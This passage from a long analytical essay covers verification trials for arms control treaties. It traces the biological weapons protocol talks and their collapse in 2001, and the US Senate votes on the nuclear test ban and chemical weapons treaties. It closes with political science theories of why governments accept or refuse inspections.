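While the experts were at work, the Netherlands and Canada held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, where a company tests production on a small scale. The three governments told the other delegations that the access they had given the inspectors had not compromised commercial secrets. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts nevertheless concluded that protecting such secrets needed more work.

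In July 1996, during negotiations on a protocol, governments reported three more trials. These tested "non-challenge visits", which the future treaty organisation would make to declared sites without accusing the host. The negotiators already expected to include challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Reported | Hosts and visitors | Site | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
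| 1993 | Netherlands and Canada | Large vaccine plant | No loss of commercial secrets |
| 1993 | Britain | Pharmaceutical pilot plant | No loss of commercial secrets |
| 1996 | Canada | Biological defence laboratory | Comparing records from different sources was the best way to clear up discrepancies |
| 1996 | Britain and Brazil | Instituto Butantan, São Paulo | The visit put the site's declaration in context without harming commercial interests |
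| 1996 | Australia | Biotechnology company | Inspectors could check the declaration without disrupting production |

The British and Brazilian governments reported that inspectors gained a much better understanding of the Butantan institute in São Paulo despite the short visit, and that the on-site measures on the VEREX list had worked "exceptionally well in combination". The visit also gave the hosts a chance to correct mistakes and omissions in their declaration. A similar lesson from the Canadian exercise was that a visit depends heavily on well-designed declaration forms, because inspectors need something definite to check.

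The Australian inspectors protected the company's secrets with managed access, choosing production records at random instead of reading them all. The Australian government concluded that routine inspections of certain plants would "significantly deter violations by imposing a substantial risk of discovery". The trial provided little support for this, because the host had no weapons programme to hide.

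As with the chemical practice inspections, none of the published results from the five trials includes a hidden violation, so the trials provided almost no evidence on detection. They were good evidence on disruption and secrecy, since a host that had lost secrets would have had every reason to complain.

In a 1996 paper supporting visits, the European Union said they were unlikely to find concrete evidence of weapons work and expected them to help mainly by making cheating harder. A government that wants to hide a weapons programme will prefer a legitimate site, where it can explain the equipment and expertise. If inspectors may arrive at 24 hours' notice, it has to remove the evidence or move the work to a secret site, where the equipment and expertise are harder to explain. Inspectors might also notice inconsistencies in what staff told them, which other states could then follow up.

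The deterrent effect of random visits depends on their number. If states declare 1,000 sites and inspectors make 50 visits a year, a given site has a 5 percent chance of a visit in any year and a 23 percent chance over five years. Those odds might worry a cautious government, but a determined one could accept the risk or leave the site off its declaration.

### Hosts with something to hide

Iraq provided the test that the trials lacked, because its government had made biological weapons and denied it for years. The UN special commission, UNSCOM, found that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria grow, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, and it disclosed much more after a senior official defected that August. UNSCOM's inspectors had visited the main production site, Al Hakam, several times since 1991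 without being able to prove what it was for.

UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq had powers that no treaty would grant, yet they could not be sure they knew of every site. By 1997 they were regularly monitoring 86 biological sites and had made more than 150 visits to them in six months. According to UNSCOM's April 1997 report, which Pearson cites, the resident team was still finding sites with dual-use equipment that Iraq should have declared. He took this as proof of the value of regular visits. It also shows how much a government can leave out of its declarations even with inspectors in the country.

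The other hard case was the Soviet Union. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large weapons programme hidden in supposedly civilian institutes. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four of these institutes, where their hosts denied that the work was offensive and restricted what the visitors could see. Soviet experts toured American sites in December. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

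In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a more ambitious arrangement, under which each could visit any non-military biological site of the others at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. American and British teams went to Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited American and British ones, including commercial pharmaceutical plants. The three governments had meant to visit military sites next but could not agree on the rules. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Western governments never gained access to the Russian military laboratories that most worried them.

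The three-country visits were the closest biological counterpart to the joint nuclear measurements of 1988, but their task was much harder. The visitors had to judge what a building was for, sometimes years after its owners had stopped or moved the suspect work, whereas the 1988 teams measured announced explosions. The visitors learned a great deal about the Soviet programme but did not settle the dispute over the military sites.

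### From expert study to draft protocol

A special conference of the parties considered the VEREX report in September 1994 and set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol. Tóth chaired this group as well. At the conference the American representative, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol should help by establishing "an official benchmark for identifying discrepancies or ambiguities". Seven years later he delivered the American statement rejecting the protocol.

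The group had a much wider task than VEREX. It had to negotiate on definitions, confidence-building measures, compliance and international cooperation. Cooperation mattered to many developing countries because the convention promises them access to biological technology for peaceful purposes. They objected to Western export controls, and better inspection methods could not resolve that dispute.

The trial visits had little visible effect on the talks. Canada, Britain, Brazil and Australia reported their results at the July 1996 session. At the same session, the official responsible for the compliance section issued a summary in which the key question about visits was still whether they would be "cost-effective and useful". Pearson complained that the summary did not seem to reflect the successful trials. In September the text on visits consisted of separate proposals in square brackets, which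 negotiators use to mark disputed wording. Some delegations still objected to the cost, the burden on industry and the risk to company secrets.

Supporters caused some of the confusion by using the term "non-challenge visit" for random visits to any declared site, visits to clear up an ambiguity, and help that a state had asked for. Random visits were the most contentious, and Pearson noted that no government had set out all the arguments for them in one paper.

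Pearson answered the objections by arguing that the future organisation would need a permanent staff of inspectors for emergencies anyway, so it could send them on random visits at little extra cost and keep them in practice. If the treaty offered only challenge inspections, a state would have to accuse another before anyone could look into a doubt. No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2005, which supports his point.

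*Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) traces how the negotiations ended. Borrie and Lennane had taken part as diplomats for New Zealand and Australia. The negotiating group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The last version of the draft text had 1,222 opening square brackets and 1,221 closing ones. By then, most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification" and spoke instead of enhancing confidence in compliance.

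In 2001 Tóth tried to break the deadlock with a compromise text. It kept random visits but turned them into "transparency visits", for which the host would get two weeks' notice and decide how much access to give. These terms protected secrets better than the 24 hours' notice that the European Union had wanted, but they gave up most of the surprise on which the EU had based its case for deterrence.

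Other governments besides the United States were dissatisfied with the text. In May 2001, China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for negotiations to resume on the old draft, including its bracketed passages.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the protocol text, even if it were amended. His main objections were that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter states seeking biological weapons. He also said it would put secret American work on biological defence at risk and expose American companies' confidential business information.

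Supporters of the protocol replied that it should be compared with the existing convention, which had no inspections, and not with an ideal. They also pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had ratified, allowed more intrusive inspections of industry. Some added that American negotiators had pressed for limits that weakened the text.

One of the three American reasons was the protection of business secrets. Five governments had reported from trials at vaccine, pharmaceutical and biotechnology sites that inspectors could work without harming commercial interests. The United States relied on general arguments about what spies might learn and did not respond to these results. But the trial hosts had volunteered and the inspectors were friendly, whereas American companies feared inspectors sent by rivals. A trial at an American plant with a mixed international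 team would have addressed that fear more directly.

Only one trial, the Canadian visit to a defence laboratory, addressed defence secrets. It carried less weight because the United States had far more to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to find out how easily someone else could do so. Critics of the American decision thought such projects helped explain the government's reluctance to admit inspectors. But the experiment also supported the American argument that a small plant could escape notice.

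The trials did not refute the first reason, that the protocol would not catch cheaters. The VEREX experts had found no measure that could catch them on its own, the European Union had conceded that visits would rarely find concrete evidence, and no trial had included a violation. The critics could fairly say that deterrence does not require certain detection, but both they and the administration, which took the opposite view, had only arguments to support their positions.

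Many Western governments expressed disappointment, and some states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries, criticised the United States much more harshly. Revill and colleagues note that other major powers shared some of the American concerns. The negotiations collapsed once the United States, the largest Western party, had rejected the text. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year.

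### Industry's two answers

American drug companies had more influence on the outcome than the trials did. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine and random visits and would accept inspections only where there was a specific suspicion. A drug company may spend years developing a microbe strain and its growing conditions, which a competitor could copy from a small sample or a few figures.

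The chemical industry had faced similar risks but supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nikita Smidovich, a former UNSCOM inspector quoted by Revill and colleagues, attributed the difference to the chemical companies' "historical guilt" about their part in making weapons. Pharmaceutical companies had no such history. The chemical negotiators had also involved companies early, through trials at commercial plants in many countries, whereas the biological trials were few and took place mostly outside the United States.

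Some scientists and managers in the industry disagreed with the association. Amy Smithson, who had written the critical review of the chemical convention's first years, brought together a group of them to consider how inspections could work in practice. They thought the visits in the 2001 text were too weak to reveal much, which was nearly the opposite of the association's complaint. Smithson published their plans for trial inspections in *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004).

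The plans came from people who knew how a plant runs and where an inconsistency would show up. They thought field trials could help answer the central question of whether a properly staffed and equipped team could tell legitimate work from weapons work. But the plans appeared three years after the government had rejected the protocol, and the administration had no negotiation in which to use the results.

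### Voluntary visits and new disputes

The parties resumed meeting in 2002 without a mandate to negotiate on verification. Some governments then developed a form of visit that needed no treaty. In December 2013 France invited foreign experts to Paris for a pilot "peer review" of how it carried out the convention. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another, and Germany opened a military medical laboratory to foreign experts in 2016. In 2018 Georgia received visitors at a laboratory that Russia had accused of secret weapons work.

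The host of a peer review chooses the site, the visitors and the programme. The visits can spread good practice and make a country's research easier to understand, much as the exchange visits on the VEREX list were meant to. Peer reviews cannot show that a state is complying, because a state with a weapons programme can leave the relevant laboratory off the tour or decline to take part.

In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and both denied it. Russia called a consultation of the parties and then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. The Council rejected the request in November, with only Russia and China voting in favour. There was no standing body of inspectors whose findings both sides had agreed in advance to consider.

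### The talks in 2026

The December 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, advances in science, and international cooperation. Guthrie (2025), who reports on the convention's meetings for a network of non-governmental organisations, writes that the group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025 and had to continue in 2026.

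The ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with most of the report agreed. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), 93.5 percent of the text was agreed or close to agreement. Almost all the paragraphs on verification were agreed, but they only set out what future discussions of it might cover. They do not create inspections, and negotiations on a new protocol would still be some way off.

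The report's more concrete proposals would create two new bodies, one to assess scientific advances and the other to support cooperation. Delegates made progress on the scientific body in August but remained divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology. Some wanted easier access for peaceful use, and others insisted on their right to refuse transfers that might help someone make weapons, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). This is largely the same dispute over exports and cooperation that hampered the talks of the 1990s.

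Revill and colleagues had proposed a more technical starting point, a "VEREX 2.0" that would re-examine the 21 measures and consider methods that have appeared or improved since. These include microbial forensics, which compares the genetic material of microbes to trace where they came from, and the systematic use of open-source data. They thought a series of limited steps was more realistic than a return to the comprehensive treaty of the 1990s. They also warned that better tools would be of little use without an agreed procedure for raising and responding to suspicions.

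The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that Guterres urged the delegates to agree that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt the recommendations. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought the parties would then be back where they were in 2021, before verification returned to the agenda.

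## What happened when the treaties came to a vote

Between 1990 and 1999 the US Senate voted on three of the agreements whose verification methods governments had tried out. The biological protocol never reached a vote. Senators approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty unanimously, approved the Chemical Weapons Convention with seven more votes than it needed and rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Opponents of each treaty argued at some point that the United States could not verify it, so the three votes show how far the trials helped to answer that argument.

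| Treaty | Signed | First sent to the Senate | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | July 1976 | 25 September 1990 | Approved unanimously |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | November 1993 | 24 April 1997 | Approved, 74 to 26 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 1996 | September 1997 | 13 October 1999 | Rejected, 48 to 51 |

### Sixteen years to a unanimous vote

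President Ford sent the threshold treaty and its companion treaty on peaceful explosions to the Senate on 29 July 1976. Charges of Soviet cheating soon made approval difficult. Ifft recalls that most of the charges reached the public through leaks to conservative newspaper columnists, and that the White House was unprepared for the controversy even though scientists had warned it how uncertain the yield estimates were.

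The treaty then lost the support of people who wanted tighter limits on testing. President Carter, who took office in 1977, hoped for a complete ban and withdrew both treaties from the Senate. According to van der Vink and Paine, he thought a limit of 150 kilotons did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. His administration also feared that a third of the senators plus one could block the treaty unless it came with conditions that would rule out an early agreement on a full ban, and better measurements would not have removed that risk.

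The second attempt came in January 1987. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 224 to 155 for a one-year American halt if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. Reagan instead offered Gorbachev step-by-step negotiations towards "limiting and ultimately ending nuclear testing" if the two sides first solved the verification problems of the old treaties. He then asked the Senate to approve those treaties on condition that they would not take effect until verification improved. At the hearings several senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions with enough confidence, and the treaties again failed to reach a final vote.

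By 1990 the first Bush administration could submit the treaties with new protocols based on measurements each side had made at the other's test site in 1988. Senate leaders agreed beforehand that nobody would offer amendments. The resolution endorsed both continued American testing and negotiations towards a complete ban, so senators who disagreed about the future of testing could all vote for it.

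The 1990 vote is the best evidence that a trial changed votes. Senators had objected to the measurements in 1987, but none voted against the treaty after the two governments tried out on-site measurement and wrote it into a protocol. Ifft reports that both sides gained confidence from the experiment and that ratification then "proceeded smoothly". But senators were also following the administration both times, and its witnesses called the treaty unverifiable in 1987 and vouched for it in 1990. The experiment gave the US government a reason to change its position without conceding that its earlier charges were wrong.

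Approval also required the United States to give up very little. Both countries had observed the limit since 1976, and had since carried out about 220 underground explosions in the American case and about 278 in the Soviet case. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory testified in 1987 that larger tests just before the limit took effect had given his laboratory the data it needed to certify new strategic warheads.

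### The argument that officials used verification to delay a ban

Van der Vink and Paine thought the measurement dispute was largely a pretext, and that the long delay had more to do with disagreement inside the American government over whether to limit testing at all. The Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing, and early ratification would have turned attention to the next step, a complete ban. As long as officials could say that nobody could verify a limit of 150 kilotons, a ban on all explosions looked out of reach. CORRTEX, the on-site method the administrations favoured, also suited their wish to keep testing, because it cannot find a secret test and so years of work on it brought a full ban no closer.

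They also pointed to a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether the United States could verify a test limit opposed further limits.

Their strongest evidence comes from people inside the government. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear forces and arms control, said in September 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. The more time negotiators spent on techniques irrelevant to a full ban, he wrote, the easier it would be to "stave off demands" for one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing CORRTEX with seismic stations on Soviet territory would serve no practical purpose, and complained to the same committee that there were too few data to support the seismologists' claims.

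Some of their other evidence is weaker. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, then withdrew the offer after the Soviet side had accepted it. But President Carter wanted a ban, and new controls on exporting technology after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan gave the United States a separate reason to withdraw the offer.

The administration argued that distant seismic measurements were too uncertain, that a violation could have real military value, and that the two governments should settle this before taking on anything harder. It was open about its opposition to a full ban. Reagan had set those negotiations aside in 1982 and called a ban a long-term objective. The method the administration promoted also produced a working protocol. The Soviet government went along with this approach. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that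 Moscow did not want to offend Washington while the two were negotiating larger weapons cuts, and van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons designers also welcomed a way to put off a ban.

Reagan's 1986 offer provides a test of these two accounts. If verification was the main obstacle, solving it should have led to talks on further limits. Instead, the Bush administration told the Senate in 1990 that the treaties first had to be carried out for an undefined period. This supports the view that the administration would have resisted a ban whatever the measurements showed. It does not show that officials invented their doubts, and Gaffney described the hopes of some colleagues, not a decision by the president. The delay argument also cannot explain the first failure in the Senate, because Carter gave up the treaty to pursue a ban.

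Congress did more than the trial to end American testing. In September 1992, after Russia and France had halted their own tests, it imposed a nine-month moratorium, limited the country to 15 tests after that, and banned testing from late 1996 unless another country tested.

### The chemical convention's deadline and its 28 conditions

Republican administrations had negotiated most of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and President Clinton, a Democrat, sent it to the Senate in November 1993. After the 1994 elections, Jesse Helms, a Republican who opposed the convention, became chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations, and the convention needed his cooperation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification*, Helms held it up to gain leverage for his plan to reorganise the government's foreign policy agencies.

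The Senate Foreign Relations Committee sent the treaty to the full Senate in April 1996. Its report, *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, recommended approval with seven conditions, though some members attached dissenting views. Senators were due to vote that September, in the middle of a presidential campaign. Then Bob Dole, the Republican candidate and former Senate leader, wrote that he would support the treaty only if it could be verified and covered all the countries that mattered. The administration lacked the 67 votes it needed and asked for a postponement.

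The convention could take effect without the United States. On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which set entry into force for 29 April 1997. If the United States was still outside by then, it would have no seat on the Executive Council and no American inspectors. Its companies would also face the convention's trade restrictions on non-members, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated could cost them up to 600 million dollars a year in exports. The United States could legally ratify later, so the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, called the deadline artificial. But ratifying late would have meant missing the organisation's first decisions.

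Military leaders, like industry, supported the treaty. Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that the United States had already begun to destroy its own stockpile of more than 29,000 tonnes, so the convention would require other countries to do what the Americans were already doing. Three former secretaries of defence testified against the treaty in April 1997, including James Schlesinger, who in 1974 had insisted on the 150-kiloton limit for nuclear tests. Opponents expected the most dangerous states to stay out or cheat, and feared that the treaty's promises of assistance and trade in chemicals would help those states acquire weapons.

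On verification, opponents relied on a 1993 estimate in which the American intelligence agencies judged that a determined government could preserve a small secret programme by exploiting the delays and the managed access rules in challenge inspections. Managed access was the main product of the British practice inspections, which had shown how a host could protect secrets. Opponents could therefore cite the same rules that reassured armed forces and companies as evidence that a violator could hide. The trials could not refute this, because none of their hosts had hidden a violation.

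Trial evidence probably influenced the vote mainly through the chemical industry. American plants had hosted practice visits, and their managers knew roughly what an inspection would involve. Opponents warned that inspectors would overwhelm businesses and steal their secrets, but the companies at risk were telling senators to approve the treaty. The trade restrictions also gave companies a strong financial reason to support it, so it is impossible to tell how much of their support came from the trials.

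Political bargaining secured the last votes. Clinton agreed to reorganise the foreign policy agencies, including merging the arms control agency into the State Department. The two sides settled 28 conditions in advance and left five for the Senate to decide. Those five would have delayed American ratification until Russia and several hostile states had joined, required the president to bar inspectors from certain countries, demanded changes to the articles on assistance and trade, and set a very high standard for detecting violations. The Senate removed all five. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, announced his support on the day of the vote, after Clinton had promised in writing to withdraw from the convention if other members misused the articles on assistance and trade.

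The convention passed on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect, with 29 Republicans in favour. Eight changed votes would have defeated it. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) includes an account of the campaign headed "Bungling a No-Brainer". Parachini, who had chaired a coalition of more than 20 organisations that campaigned for the treaty, was more hopeful in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (1997). He thought the result proved that the two parties could still cooperate.

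Several conditions limited the verification that the trials had prepared. If a company refused to admit inspectors, the government would need a search warrant, and for a challenge inspection it would have to show probable cause, as in a criminal case. The president also had to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. The tests organised by Finland had shown that laboratories in several countries could identify chemical agents reliably, but this did not address the senators' worry that foreign laboratories would learn American trade secrets.

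### The test ban debate of October 1999

Helms refused to hold hearings on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty for two years. He wanted the Senate to deal first with changes to a missile defence treaty and with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In the summer of 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked him for hearings, and one of them threatened to hold up other business. On 30 September Lott unexpectedly offered a vote within two weeks, and the Democrats agreed to it, with 14 hours of debate.

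Supporters soon realised that they did not have the votes. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to put off the vote, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few Republicans refused. On 13 October a last attempt to defer the treaty, probably until 2001, failed. International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) reported that even some opponents, such as the Republican John Warner, had tried to avoid a vote because of the message rejection would send abroad.

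The treaty received 48 votes in favor and 51 against, with one senator voting "present". It needed 66 of the 99 votes cast. Four Republicans supported it, and no Democrat opposed it. Dannheisser (1999), in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, noted that this was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected an arms control agreement negotiated by the executive branch.

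Senators and expert witnesses raised objections of three kinds.

Opponents argued that Russia or China could gain an advantage from tests too small for the network to detect, or from larger ones muffled in an underground cavity. Ten days before the vote, the *Washington Post* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Paul Robinson, the director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, had led the American negotiators on the threshold treaty's new protocol. He warned senators that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it kept to a zero-yield limit while others tested up to the limit of detection.

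Supporters cited evidence from the network rehearsals. The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America issued a joint statement that the finished system would detect events of magnitude 4, or explosions of about one kiloton, and locate them to within 1,000 square kilometres. The evaluators of the 1995 test had forecast the same figures. A senator could accept all of them and still vote against the treaty, because they did not show whether an undetected test of half a kiloton mattered. The dispute over Soviet yields had been about the accuracy of a measurement, but in 1999 the two sides disagreed mainly about what counted as adequate verification, which a seismic trial could not settle.

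Schlesinger and other former defence secretaries argued that confidence in American nuclear weapons would decline without tests. The United States had not tested since September 1992. Instead, the Energy Department used inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulations to find and repair defects in ageing warheads. The programme's most important facilities were unfinished in 1999, and the directors of the weapons laboratories could not promise senators that it would always succeed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and four of his predecessors supported the treaty, but the backing of senior officers, which had helped the chemical convention, was not enough this time. The international verification trials had no bearing on the former secretaries' objection, because it concerned the condition of American warheads.

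In the 1999 debate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, some senators complained that they had no time to study the matter. *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kimball, 2009) reports that Chuck Hagel, a Republican who voted against the treaty, told his colleagues that they were "trapped in a political swamp". According to the U.S. Senate record, a supporter of the treaty said near the end of the debate, "I think this is about arms control, not just about this treaty."

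Historians and campaigners still disagree about which objections decided the vote. Lott said afterwards that the vote had been about the treaty's substance. Kimball, who campaigned for the test ban, blames political miscalculation by its supporters, partisan division and senators' failure to explore the main issues. Owens (1999) defended the Republican majority against Clinton's charge of "reckless partisanship" in *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*. The letter from 62 senators suggests that procedure had an effect, since many of the signatories would have preferred no decision to a rejection. But procedure does not explain why supporters were 18 votes short. A longer debate would have had to win over more than a third of those who voted no. I know of no senator who attributed a change of mind to the seismic rehearsals.

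### How the National Academies answered the objections

After the defeat, the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government on science, asked a panel of physicists, seismologists and former weapons designers to examine the technical objections. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) concluded that the United States could stay confident in its existing weapons without testing, provided the government paid for the work. The panel found that the finished monitoring network would reliably detect and identify explosions of one kiloton or more in every environment if nobody tried to hide them. For explosions in hard rock, the limit was about 0.1 kilotons across much of the northern hemisphere.

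The panel also took two methods of deliberate evasion seriously, muffling an explosion in a cavity and hiding it among the blasts at a mine. It judged that a tester could not be confident of concealing anything above one or two kilotons. Countries with little testing experience would find such concealment difficult. Experienced countries might manage it, but would learn less of value from such small tests.

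A second panel updated the work in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), using another decade of experience with the network and the weapons programme. The panel found that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable for the foreseeable future without testing, again provided that the government maintained the necessary staff, facilities and funding. The network's seismic detection threshold had fallen well below one kiloton worldwide for unmuffled explosions. The panel thought that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to develop strategic weapons outside their past experience, and that monitors would probably detect such tests even if either country tried to hide them.

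The two studies gave a fuller answer to the objection about the arsenal than to the one about detection. Senators who worried that warheads would deteriorate could compare the predictions of 1999 with twenty years of inspections. But the studies could also be read as confirmation that very small tests might go unnoticed, which left the objection open for any senator who wanted proof that nobody was testing at any level. The panels replied that such tests would bring little military benefit, which is a judgement about whether detection is good enough.

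The Senate has not voted on the treaty again. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that he did not have the votes then and had even fewer after Republicans gained six seats in 2010. He instead used his influence to win approval for a strategic weapons treaty with Russia. The first Trump administration declined to seek ratification, and President Biden supported the treaty but did not press the Senate to consider it. The second study therefore had no vote to influence.

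### The rule of 44 states

Even a favourable vote in 1999 would not have brought the test ban into force, because all 44 states in its Annex 2 must ratify first. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), negotiators chose the states that had formally taken part in the 1996 session of the Geneva disarmament conference and appeared on an International Atomic Energy Agency list of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The rule was meant to ensure that every country with the means to build a bomb had joined the treaty before it bound anyone.

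The test ban would have been in force for more than twenty years if it had needed ratification by any 65 states, as the chemical convention did. If the chemical convention had needed the 44 states that the test ban requires, it would still not be in force, because Egypt and North Korea have never signed it and Israel has not ratified it. The US Senate was under pressure when it voted on the chemical convention in 1997, because the convention would take effect on a set date whether or not the Senate approved it. The test ban could have no such date, because all 44 states had to ratify it first.

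The states that have ratified the treaty can meet every two years to look for ways to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement that all 44 listed states ratify. Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 to do so, in February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). Since then the number of missing ratifications has risen from eight to nine. In October 2023 President Putin proposed revoking Russia's ratification to match the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified. The Russian parliament agreed, and the revocation became law in November. Russia remains a signatory and still hosts monitoring stations.

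States outside the list have continued to join. On 7 July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, which completed the treaty's coverage of the Pacific region, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). These ratifications strengthen the norm against testing but do not bring the treaty closer to entry into force.

The greater risk in late 2026 is that testing will resume. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright quickly denied that the government planned nuclear explosions, and it had carried out none by late September 2026. In August, according to the Associated Press, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu warned that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing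 in secret, and both deny it.

Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was meanwhile pushing for a smaller arrangement with China, in which each country would visit the other's nuclear sites. The two governments could agree to such visits without a Senate vote, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their joint measurements in 1988.

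## Which explanation fits the four cases

Technical maturity, political will, domestic ratification politics and the resolution of a measurement dispute each seem to explain at least one of the four outcomes. To choose among them, it helps to know why governments accept some verification arrangements and refuse others. Three political science theories address this question, and they differ on what a trial can do.

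### Adequate verification as a political settlement

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) follows the test ban talks from the first plans for international control of atomic energy to the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete ban was not a priority, even if the United States could verify it. Gallagher found that governments agree on verification when the key players at home and abroad want an accord and believe that workable verification will not cost too much.

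She gives two reasons why talks fail. The superpowers designed verification as a contest between adversaries, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy. People who did not want arms control also made the real difficulties worse in order to block or weaken an agreement.

On this view, no measurement determines how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) illustrates this in *Proving the Negative* with the early 1963 talks on a complete test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a technical calculation.

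Krass thought, in a 1985 SIPRI book, that political context was more likely to shape how people read the evidence than the evidence was to change the context. In 1988, for example, American officials treated an on-site reading above 150 kilotons for their own test as harmless.

If Gallagher is right, a trial can discredit extreme claims about what monitors can or cannot detect, but it will lead to ratification only if the people who could block the treaty are prepared to accept a good result.

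### Access that reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control agreements are uncommon because inspections reveal more than compliance. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned weapons also learns things that would help in attacking it. This discourages agreements even though limiting weapons would save both rivals money and inspectors with enough access could catch any cheating.

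They set this out in a bargaining model. One state may try to arm in secret and the other watches. An attempt costs k, succeeds with probability λ in a given period and then brings a gain G. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. S is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance, and it withdraws the reward when it discovers the attempt or when the new weapons appear. Leaving out the model's small discount for future benefits, the state will comply if

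[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, k is 0.4, S is 4 and G is 12. Monitoring then has to catch a cheater at least 37.5 percent of the time. If a more valuable weapon raises G to 16, the minimum rises to 62.5 percent.

The model also implies a maximum level of inspection. If inspections expose enough military secrets, the watching state will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement, so the inspected state will refuse the inspections. If the inspected state in this example can safely allow only a 50 percent chance of detection, the two states can limit the first weapon but not the second.

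States can avoid the problem if their own satellites and spies provide enough information. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and shipyards were easy to watch. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty did not want to reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British guarantee.

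Iraq is a more recent example of a host with secrets other than the banned weapons. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. According to Coe and Vaynman, senior American officials wrongly took his fear for his safety as evidence of weapons. No host that volunteers for a trial has that much to fear, so friendly exercises are a poor guide to how a threatened government will behave.

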